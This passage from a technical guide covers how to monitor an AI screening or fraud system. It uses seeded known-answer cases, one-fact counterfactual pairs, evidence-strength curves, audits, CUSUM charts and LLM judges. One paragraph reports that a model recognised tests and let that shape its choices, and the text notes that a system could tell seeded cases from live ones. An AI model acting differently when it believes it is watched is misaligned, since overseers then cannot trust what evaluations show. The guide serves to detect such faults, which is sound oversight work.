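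Using the same seeds every month makes the months comparable, but the seeds become less useful over time because applicants and fraudsters change their behaviour, and the next version of a model may have trained on a published test. *AgentAbstain* addresses this with a program that generates new pairs of tasks on demand. If all the seeds are new each month, though, the operator can't tell a harder batch from a worse system. The operator can keep some seeds fixed and replace the rest. If the score falls on both sets, the system has probably changed. If it falls only on the new set, the new cases may be harder, or of a kind that the system can't handle.

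Language models may also recognise a test, though this distorts the result only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of automated audit transcripts, the company found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

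Those audits tested a model's general conduct, and an ordinary-looking loan application offers fewer clues that it is a test. But 40 applications that arrive at midnight from one address would be easy to spot. The operator can train a simple classifier to separate seeds from live applications, and if it succeeds, the model could probably tell them apart too. Operational metrics also help, because if the system takes longer or abstains more often on seeds than on similar live applications, it is treating them differently.

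### Pairs that differ in one fact

Suppose a grant is open only to organisations that registered at least two years ago. A tester writes a sound application from an organisation that registered five years ago, then makes a copy with the registration date changed to last month. The system gets credit only if it accepts the original and rejects the copy.

A system that ignores the date gives the same answer to both applications in a pair, so it gets exactly half of the individual applications right but none of the pairs. As in *AgentAbstain*, a system that decides at random gets at most 25% of the pairs right.

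The pattern of answers also helps locate a fault. The table applies if the screening system decides every case, normally accepts 90% of sound applications and 10% of faulty ones, and makes independent errors on the two members of a pair.

| Condition | Single cases right | Both right | Same answer to both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Registration date missing from every file | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
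| Files attached to the wrong applicants | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Sign of the evidence reversed | 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |

Single-case accuracy is 50% both when the date is missing and when files are mixed up, but the pairs distinguish the two faults. Without the date, the two applications in a pair look identical and receive the same decision. In a mix-up, each is judged on another applicant's file, so the decisions vary at random. Real results would be less clear, because a language model can answer the same input differently on two occasions. It also helps to count double acceptances and double rejections separately. If most pairs that receive the same answer are double acceptances, the system may be able to tell the applications apart but apply too lenient a criterion.

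Scoring pairs adds the most information when a system is doing badly. If the system accepts a share H of the sound members and a share F of the faulty ones, the share of pairs it gets right is between H − F and the smaller of H and 1 − F. This range is 80% to 90% in the earlier month, so the single-case results almost determine the pair score, but it widens to 0% to 50% in the later month.

*Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (2026) checked this kind of test with a deliberately useless system that stored its answers to the original cases and repeated them whatever the new evidence was. It was right on every original case but scored zero for responding to changed evidence. The paper's own decision gate got credit for 55 of 58 pairs. In the other three, it responded appropriately to the changed evidence but got no credit because its original answer had been wrong. To isolate the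 response to evidence, a tester can count only the pairs with a correct original answer, which here gives 55 out of 55. The study's language models did not receive the changed cases, so these figures support the test but do not show how well language models would do on it.

Each pair tests only one fact, so the tester needs pairs for each fact that can decide a case. Otherwise, a system could handle every registration date correctly and still ignore the applicants' accounts. An edit can also make a case contradict itself. If the tester changes an organisation's registration date to last month but leaves five years of accounts in the application, a careful system might abstain because of the contradiction.

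The same technique can test an explanation. In one risk-scoring system that Pandey describes, the model flagged the right cases, but the explanations it produced cited geography as the reason. Changing the geography hardly altered the predictions, so the explanations were wrong. An auditor who relied on the explanations alone would have looked for faults in the wrong data.

### Repeated tries and close variants

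Trying each case only once doesn't show whether an error is occasional or permanent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They solved every family when one success in four was enough, but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when all four had to succeed. At the other extreme, one model solved nearly every family at least once but succeeded consistently on only 18.6% of them.

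Judging by the averages, most of the errors that remain in the best models seem to be occasional. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors at random gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. If it instead always failed on the same 3% of families and made no other errors, it would get 97% of families fully right. The observed 85.8% is much closer to the first figure. An operator can send a type of application that the system always gets wrong to human reviewers, but an occasional error could affect any applicant.

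Requiring four successes also makes a small decline look larger. If accuracy on single tries falls from 99% to 95%, and errors are independent, the share of families with four successes falls from 96% to 81%. But this does not make the test more sensitive, because 100 families take 400 tries. The 4-point fall over 400 single tries and the 15-point fall over 100 families are both a little under four standard errors.

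An average score can hide poor performance on one type of input. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved visual perception far less than it improved answers to text and symbolic questions. A screening system that reads scanned bank statements might get worse at reading scans while still scoring well on typed forms. The operator should score the cases with known answers separately for each type of document.

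The exam does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for how surprising a wrong answer would be. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google asks the public for more questions that current models get wrong. The new questions are meant to keep the test up to date, since the best models improved significantly on it within six months. The researchers published only about a fifth of the questions, which makes it harder to train later models on the rest.

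### Plotting decisions against the strength of the evidence

Testers can also grade cases by the strength of their evidence. For the screening system, a tester might write applications in which three documents support the applicant's stated income (+3), two do (+2), and so on down to three documents that contradict it (−3). A plot of the share accepted at each level is called a psychometric curve. If a system decides some cases at random and the rest on the evidence, the curve is roughly:

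share accepted = L/2 + (1 − L) / (1 + e^(−a(x − t)))

Here x is the strength of the evidence. The slope a measures discrimination and the 50% crossing point t is the criterion, as in FLIPACT, the test by Dong and colleagues. L is the lapse rate, the share of cases that the system decides at random. Half of these guesses are wrong even when the evidence is overwhelming, so L is about twice the error rate on the easiest cases.

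The table gives the share accepted at each level for five systems that decide every case. Each level has the same number of applications.

| System | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 | Accepted overall | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally (a = 2, t = 0, L = 0) | 0% | 2% | 12% | 88% | 98% | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| Shallower slope (a = 0.5) | 18% | 27% | 38% | 62% | 73% | 82% | 50% | 72% |
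| Half of cases decided at random (L = 0.5) | 25% | 26% | 31% | 69% | 74% | 75% | 50% | 73% |
| Flat curve (a = 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stricter criterion (t = 1) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 40% | 89% |

The overall acceptance rate is 50% for the normal system, both damaged systems and the system with a flat curve, whose decisions don't depend on the evidence. The rate changes only when the criterion becomes stricter, which reduces accuracy far less than the other faults do.

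Testers should look at the plotted shares of yes answers as well as the fitted curve. In 9 of the 21 language models whose criterion Dong and colleagues could determine reliably, the share of yes answers did not reach 50% at any level, so the 50% crossing point existed only on the fitted curve.

Different faults can also produce nearly the same curve. In the table, the shallower slope and the random decisions lead to almost equal accuracy, and their curves differ by at most 7 points at any level. With only a few dozen applications per level, chance could easily hide that difference.

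Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) showed how to separate such faults in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*. They trained rats to listen to clicks from two loudspeakers and choose the side that had played more. On very easy trials the rats were right about 90% of the time. They then used a drug to inactivate a frontal region on both sides of the brain in four rats. Performance fell by about 10%, and the curve relating the rats' choices to the difference in clicks became shallower. The rats still responded normally when a light showed them which side to choose, so the drug had not simply impaired their movement.

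The rats could have produced a curve like the one observed by forgetting the earlier clicks, or by ignoring the clicks more often and guessing. Erlich and colleagues used the exact time of every click to tell these explanations apart. They found that the rats now added up clicks over only about 0.24 seconds, down from about 0.8, and guessed no more often than before. Simpler comparisons supported this: the rats did about as well as before on sounds shorter than a quarter of a second but worse on longer ones, and later clicks influenced their choices more than earlier ones.

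The same problem could arise with the screening system. A software change might cut off the first pages of long applications, or the system might sometimes ignore an application and guess. Either fault would flatten the curve. To tell them apart, the tester can compare short applications with long ones and move the decisive document from the last page to the first. Missing pages would cause errors only in long applications with the decisive evidence near the start, whereas guessing would affect all applications equally.

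Inactivating the region on only one side of the brain made the rats favour that side. Even on the easiest trials that called for the other side, they did no better than chance. The best of the four explanations that Erlich and colleagues compared was that the rats weighed the clicks normally but then switched about half of their choices for the other side back to the favoured side. A bug that turned half of the screening system's acceptances into rejections would have a similar effect. The system would still reject applications with strong evidence against them, but it would accept at most about half of the others, however strong the evidence for them.

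### Breaking a copy on purpose

Any of these tests or the operator's alarms may be faulty. To find out, the operator can damage a copy of the system in a known way and see which of them detect the damage. *AfterVibe* (2026) does something similar for automatic checks of computer code. It runs each task's checks on three kinds of unsuitable code: the code from before the task, a version from which a language model has removed about half of the changes, and the code for a different task. If unsuitable code passes the checks, they do not test what the task was supposed to achieve.

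Swapping in evidence from another case would work for the screening system too. As an illustration, the operator could take 1,000 past applications with known answers and proceed as follows:

1. Run the copy on the applications twice without changes, to see how much each metric varies by chance.
2. Shuffle the files, so that each applicant's name is attached to another applicant's complete file, and run the copy again.
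3. Compare the runs and note which monitors raised an alarm.

As in the threshold model, commit rate and abstention rate should barely change even though accuracy falls sharply, because the copy receives the same 1,000 files in both conditions. Latency should barely change either, since a language model has the same amount to read and should write about as much. If the abstention rate jumps, the system may have detected that the name on the form differs from the name in the file, which is a useful safeguard.

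*Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* examines a data-analysis workflow where a similar gap can occur in practice. Some components check that rows of data are in the right order, but none of the monitored metrics reflects the result, so the metrics would not show an ordering error that got past those components.

The score on seeded cases should fall sharply under the shuffle, because each correct answer belongs to a particular applicant. If it stays high, the seeds are probably bypassing the step that fetches the files. The operator can then shuffle a smaller share of the files to find out how sensitive each monitor is. In the threshold model, shuffling a quarter of the files lowers selective accuracy to 79%, and shuffling a tenth lowers it to 84.8%.

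The shuffle also shows that a monitor's readings can stay surprisingly close to normal when the system can no longer distinguish sound applications from faulty ones. Suppose that 95% of applications are sound and that the system accepts 99% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones. It is right 98% of the time. With the files shuffled, it accepts 95% of the faulty applications, but it is still right 90.5% of the time because it accepts nearly all applications and nearly all are sound. An accuracy alarm set at 90% would not go off.

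*The Geometric Canary* (2026) includes an example of a measure with little room to fall. It randomly reassigned the correct labels in three datasets and recomputed a measure of how well a model's internal activity separates the classes. The measure fell to about zero in all three, but it had started at 0.60 in one dataset and at only 0.02 in another, where even a total loss of the signal would hardly change the reading.

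A monitor that catches shuffled files may still miss other faults, so the operator should repeat the test with blank fields, outdated records and missing documents. The copy must not send its decisions to real applicants. Because it runs without the load of live traffic, its latency shows how long decisions take, but not whether a busy server would time out and fall back on partial data.

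## Measuring accuracy on live decisions

Known-answer tests measure accuracy on cases that a tester wrote or chose. To know how accurate a system is on the cases it receives, the operator needs labels for some of them. The labels can come from later events, from staff who override the system or from experts who decide the case again. Each source can distort the estimate.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

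Solozobov puts the wait for a loan default at 12 to 36 months, and payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. An operator can get an earlier answer by comparing groups at the same age, such as the shares of January and February borrowers who were behind on payments after 60 days. This assumes that early outcomes predict later ones well. Fraud that customers report quickly may differ from fraud they notice late, and if customers start reporting faster, fraud will seem to have risen.

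A lender can't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it while advising a small-loan company. Repayment records existed only for loans that officers had approved, so they could show whether a model would have been right to refuse one of those loans, but not whether it would have been right to approve a loan that an officer had refused.

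Without further assumptions, an analyst can only set limits on the answer. Suppose a new model would approve 600 applications, of which officers approved 450 and refused 150. If 45 of the 450 borrowers defaulted, the default rate for all 600 could be anywhere from 7.5% to 32.5%, depending on how many of the other 150 would have defaulted.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data on such outcomes from a company that made small loans to customers in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. In that sample 66% of the loans defaulted, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans approved normally. Selection can't explain the whole gap, because even if all 18,047 applicants the lender rejected had defaulted, the rate for accepted and rejected applicants together would have been 58%. The random sample must also differ in some other way, perhaps in when the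 lender made the loans.

In a simulation by the same researchers, a credit model tested only on accepted applicants seemed to let through about 1.4% bad loans, but the true figure for new applicants was about 21%. Giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones helps only if there are some. Kozodoi and colleagues instead filled in the rejected applicants' missing outcomes at random many times, using a prior estimate of each applicant's risk, and averaged the results. This cut the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9. The prior can come from the current model's scores, and even badly distorted priors gave better estimates than ignoring the rejected applicants.

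### Random exceptions and random splits

A lender can also collect the missing outcomes by approving a few rejected applicants at random. In its good month, the screening system rejected 405 faulty applications and 45 sound ones. Approving a random 5% of these would let through about 20 faulty applications and two sound ones. After the collapse, the same 5% would contain about 11 of each, which is an obvious change. The lender would have to accept about 20 bad approvals a month for as long as the system works well. It can reduce that number by making exceptions more often near the cut-off and less often far below it, as long as every rejected applicant has some chance of approval and the lender records that chance.

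Such exceptions are often unacceptable. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses bail, where nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a court could hardly release people at random to find out. In medicine, *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes verification bias, which arises when only patients chosen for a definitive test get a definitive diagnosis. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of their treatment. It relies on experts' guesses for these patients and scores predictions for the others in the usual way.

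A lender can compare two versions of a system by splitting applications between them at random, without making exceptions to either version's decisions. Suppose each version receives 1,000 applications and approves 500. If 50 of the old version's borrowers default and 80 of the new version's do, the new version has approved 30 more bad risks and 30 fewer good ones. Both groups contained about the same number of good risks, so the new version must also have refused about 30 more of those. That makes about 60 extra errors, which the lender can calculate without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. D'Amour explains this result for human decisions made with and without AI advice. A random split can't detect a change that hurts both versions equally, such as a new kind of fraud.

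### Overrides and random audits

When staff override a decision, the operator gets a label at once, but the override rate depends on the reviewers' attention as well as on the system's errors. In its good month, the screening system made 90 errors in 900 decisions. If reviewers noticed half of them, they would override 45 decisions. In the bad month, it made 450 errors. If reviewers were tired or trusting and noticed only a tenth of them, they would again override 45, and the override rate would be 5% in both months.

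A random audit avoids this problem because chance determines which cases the reviewers examine. The reviewers should decide each case without seeing the system's decision, and the sample should include applications the system accepted, those it rejected and those on which it abstained. They should also fetch the records again. If a faulty join has attached files to the wrong applicants, a reviewer who reads the same file will agree with the system.

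If auditors sample some groups more heavily than others, as Lopez de Haro proposes, they have to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose a fraud system flags 2,000 of 100,000 payments. Auditors check 200 of the flagged payments, so each stands for 10, and 490 of the other 98,000, so each stands for 200. They find 100 frauds among the flagged payments and two among the unflagged ones. The estimate is 1,000 frauds caught and 400 missed, a hit rate of 71%. Without the weights, it would be 98%. The estimate is fragile, because one more fraud among the 490 would lower it to 62.5%.

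### Whether the evidence is still good enough

Solozobov's paper on delayed labels asks what an operator can still conclude while waiting for outcomes. It proposes seven kinds of substitute signal:

| Signal | What the operator watches | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | The model's scores | Fraudsters keep their scores looking normal |
| Feature drift | The incoming data | The data change harmlessly, or only their meaning changes |
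| Uncertainty | The model's confidence | The model is confidently wrong |
| Disagreement | Other models' answers to the same cases | All the models share a mistake |
| Operational | Reviews, complaints, overrides | Policy, season or staffing changes |
| Outcome maturity | Early labels, projected forward | Outcomes start arriving faster or slower |
| Substitute labels | Rules, anomaly scores, card-network alerts | Attackers learn to avoid them |

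A sufficiency score then rates the evidence from 0 to 1:

S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

C is the share of decisions with confirmed labels. F is freshness, which falls as the latest labels age and is 0.55 after 30 days. R is the model's measured reliability, and P is how closely current cases resemble the old ones. A is a gate that equals 1 when C and R are above set minimums and shrinks when either falls below its minimum, so fresh data can't make up for missing labels. Solozobov treats a score of at least 0.8 as sufficient and one below 0.5 as insufficient.

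Solozobov computed the score on card transactions in two ways, once with the true labels and once with R and P estimated from unlabelled signals. These are the scores after 150 days:

| Change made to the data | Score using labels | Score without labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Noise in the inputs | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Noise in the inputs and altered labels | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Altered labels only | 0.01 | 0.29 |

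Label-free monitoring missed the last of these changes, so the two scores differ most there. The score using labels fell below 0.5 within 60 days even when Solozobov changed nothing, because labels became old and scarce.

Solozobov suggests checking true outcomes at least every 30 days, as a hypothesis for others to test. The 30-day figure depends heavily on a decay rate that Solozobov set to make freshness 0.55 at day 30. The thresholds are also provisional. The test used a deliberately simple fraud model with low reliability. By the formula, its score would have been only about 0.66 on a day when every label was present and new. The experiment supports the ordering of the failures better than any particular cut-off, and it did not test whether acting on the score improves decisions.

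### How many labels an audit needs

The number of labels depends mostly on the size of the fall. Rearranging the earlier formula for the smallest detectable fall gives the approximate number an audit needs to detect a fall from p₀ to p₁:

n = [(1.64 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

This again allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detection, using a one-sided test for a fall.

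| Fall in accuracy | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 |
| 90% to 85% | 250 |
| 90% to 88% | 1,470 |
| 90% to 89% | 5,730 |
| 99% to 98% | 790 |

Eight labels are enough to detect the screening system's fall in accuracy from 90% to 50%, based on an exact calculation with an alarm set at three or more errors. A fall to 88% would be hard to confirm, because experts would have to label every decision for more than a month and a half, at 900 applications a month.

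The formula is approximate because the number of errors must be a whole number. With 69 labels, the operator would raise an alarm at 12 or more errors, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4% and a 75% chance of catching a fall to 80%. The formula also assumes that the operator knows the old accuracy. If the 90% figure comes from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs about 157 labels.

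Auditors' mistakes also increase the number of labels needed. If auditors mislabel 5% of cases at random, an accuracy of 90% will appear to be 86%, and an accuracy of 80% will appear to be 77%. Detecting the difference then takes about 106 labels instead of 69.

Accuracy on rare cases takes the largest samples to measure. Auditors need 69 frauds to find out whether a fraud system's hit rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample would need about 6,900 payments to include that many. Auditors therefore oversample suspicious payments and weight the results, or seed the queue with cases whose answers they know.

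### Adding up errors as labels arrive

Labels usually arrive a few at a time, and a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart lets an operator use them without waiting for a full batch. The chart keeps a running total that rises with each error, falls with each correct decision and never goes below zero. The operator raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level.

Suppose each error adds 6 points, each right decision subtracts 1, and the alarm level is 24. At 90% accuracy the total tends to drift down by 0.3 points per case, and at 80% it tends to drift up by 0.4. Here is a short run in which five of 12 decisions were wrong:

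| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Total | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 18 | 24 |

The alarm goes off at the twelfth case. A higher level makes false alarms rarer and real ones slower:

| Alarm level | Average cases to a false alarm (90% accuracy) | Average cases to a true alarm (80% accuracy) |
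|---|---|---|
| 18 | 184 | 32 |
| 24 | 429 | 46 |
| 30 | 923 | 61 |

With ten labels a week and a level of 24, a fall to 80% would take four to five weeks to detect, plus the time the outcomes take to arrive. A false alarm would occur about every ten months.

The points also determine which falls the chart can detect quickly. These were chosen to detect a fall to 80%. At 88% accuracy, the alarm would take 209 cases on average, only about half as long as when nothing is wrong. For measurements that follow a bell curve, Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting the reference value, the amount subtracted at each step, to half the shift the operator wants to catch. According to JMP, a statistical software company, its default CUSUM takes 38 measurements on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, compared with 155 for an ordinary control chart, which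 judges each measurement separately.

Repeating the audit's 5% test after every new label would be a mistake, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. When Li (2026) repeated a standard test on a moving window in *Who Drifted*, the test raised an alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Li proposes a method that works like betting. The stake starts at one unit, and each new label settles a bet that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for a monitor that combines a few true labels with many model-generated ones.

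### Language models as judges

Because experts are slow and expensive, many operators use a language model to grade live decisions. The pass rate is the share of decisions the model approves. Until someone has compared the model's verdicts with correct answers, the pass rate is an operational metric that can miss a fall in decision quality, just as commit rate, abstention and latency can.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a judge's quality by J, the share of right decisions it passes minus the share of wrong decisions it passes. It follows that

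pass rate = share of wrong decisions passed + J × accuracy

Suppose a judge passes 95% of right decisions and 60% of wrong ones, so J is 0.35. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the pass rate falls only from 91.5% to 88%. If J were zero, the pass rate would not change.

An operator who knows both shares can solve the equation for accuracy, but the shares may differ from one decision system to another. Fiedler asked Mistral Large to grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions. J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Applying one model's correction to the other could then produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. An operator who upgrades a decision system should therefore measure both shares again on the new system's decisions.

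Prediction-powered inference, the correction introduced in the second section, avoids borrowed error rates by subtracting the judge's average error on a fresh human-labelled sample. In that section's example, 400 human labels lowered the estimate for 100,000 decisions from 94% to 86%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance. When the judge has graded very many cases, the standard error is about

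√((share of cases on which judge and reviewer disagree − gap²) ÷ number of human labels)

The gap is the difference between the judge's and reviewers' pass rates on the labelled sample, here 8 percentage points. If the judge and reviewers disagreed on 12% of the 400 cases, the standard error is 1.7 points. The 400 human labels alone would give almost the same standard error, so the judge's 100,000 verdicts add very little precision. With 4% disagreement and a gap of 2 points, the standard error would be 1.0 points, as precise as about 1,200 human labels. A refined version, PPI++, gives a poor judge less weight, so with enough data it is at least as precise as the human labels alone.

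Asking the same LLM judge several times is no substitute for human labels. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that when scoring essays, models were consistent but each was biased in its own direction. Repeating the question therefore makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

### Judges that change

A judge can also get worse without any obvious sign in its output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the new version gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. Its replies still looked normal. They were of ordinary length, every reply checked was in the right format, and the written reasons were specific to each proposal. When asked to list defects without giving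 a score, the new version could still tell flawed proposals from clean ones, with defect counts that separated the two groups by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with −0.27 for the old version.

The other two updates did less harm. The new Qwen version gave scores about a third of a standard deviation higher, and both it and the new Gemma version separated clean from flawed test proposals better than before. The Mistral failure depended on the task, since the same version still distinguished good from bad in code review. Three updates are too few to show how often judges fail like this, but they show that an operator should test a new version on the actual task before relying on it. Zhang and Yang propose testing it with about 200 calls on proposals of known quality. If all the scores have shifted together, the operator can recalibrate them. If their order has changed, the operator has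 to score the cases again, and if the judge no longer separates clean proposals from flawed ones, the operator should not use it.

Providers can also update a judge without notice, so a drop in its scores could mean that the product got worse or that the judge got stricter. Li distinguishes the two by having the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labelled cases. Changes in the product can't affect these cases, so only a change in the judge can shift its scores on them. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also set off the product alarm, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

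A fixed set of cases can't detect every problem. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to agree with people less often because the live cases have changed, while the fixed cases stay the same. The operator therefore also needs new human labels from current traffic.

Few studies follow judges over time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judges, ran all its tests within five weeks and describes its figures as a snapshot. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports on a judge in live use, where people labelled about 300 explanations each week, including some that the judge had rejected. Throughout a large online test, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But the reviewers kept finding types of failure that the agreement scores had not revealed, and fixing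 these required changes to the grading rules.
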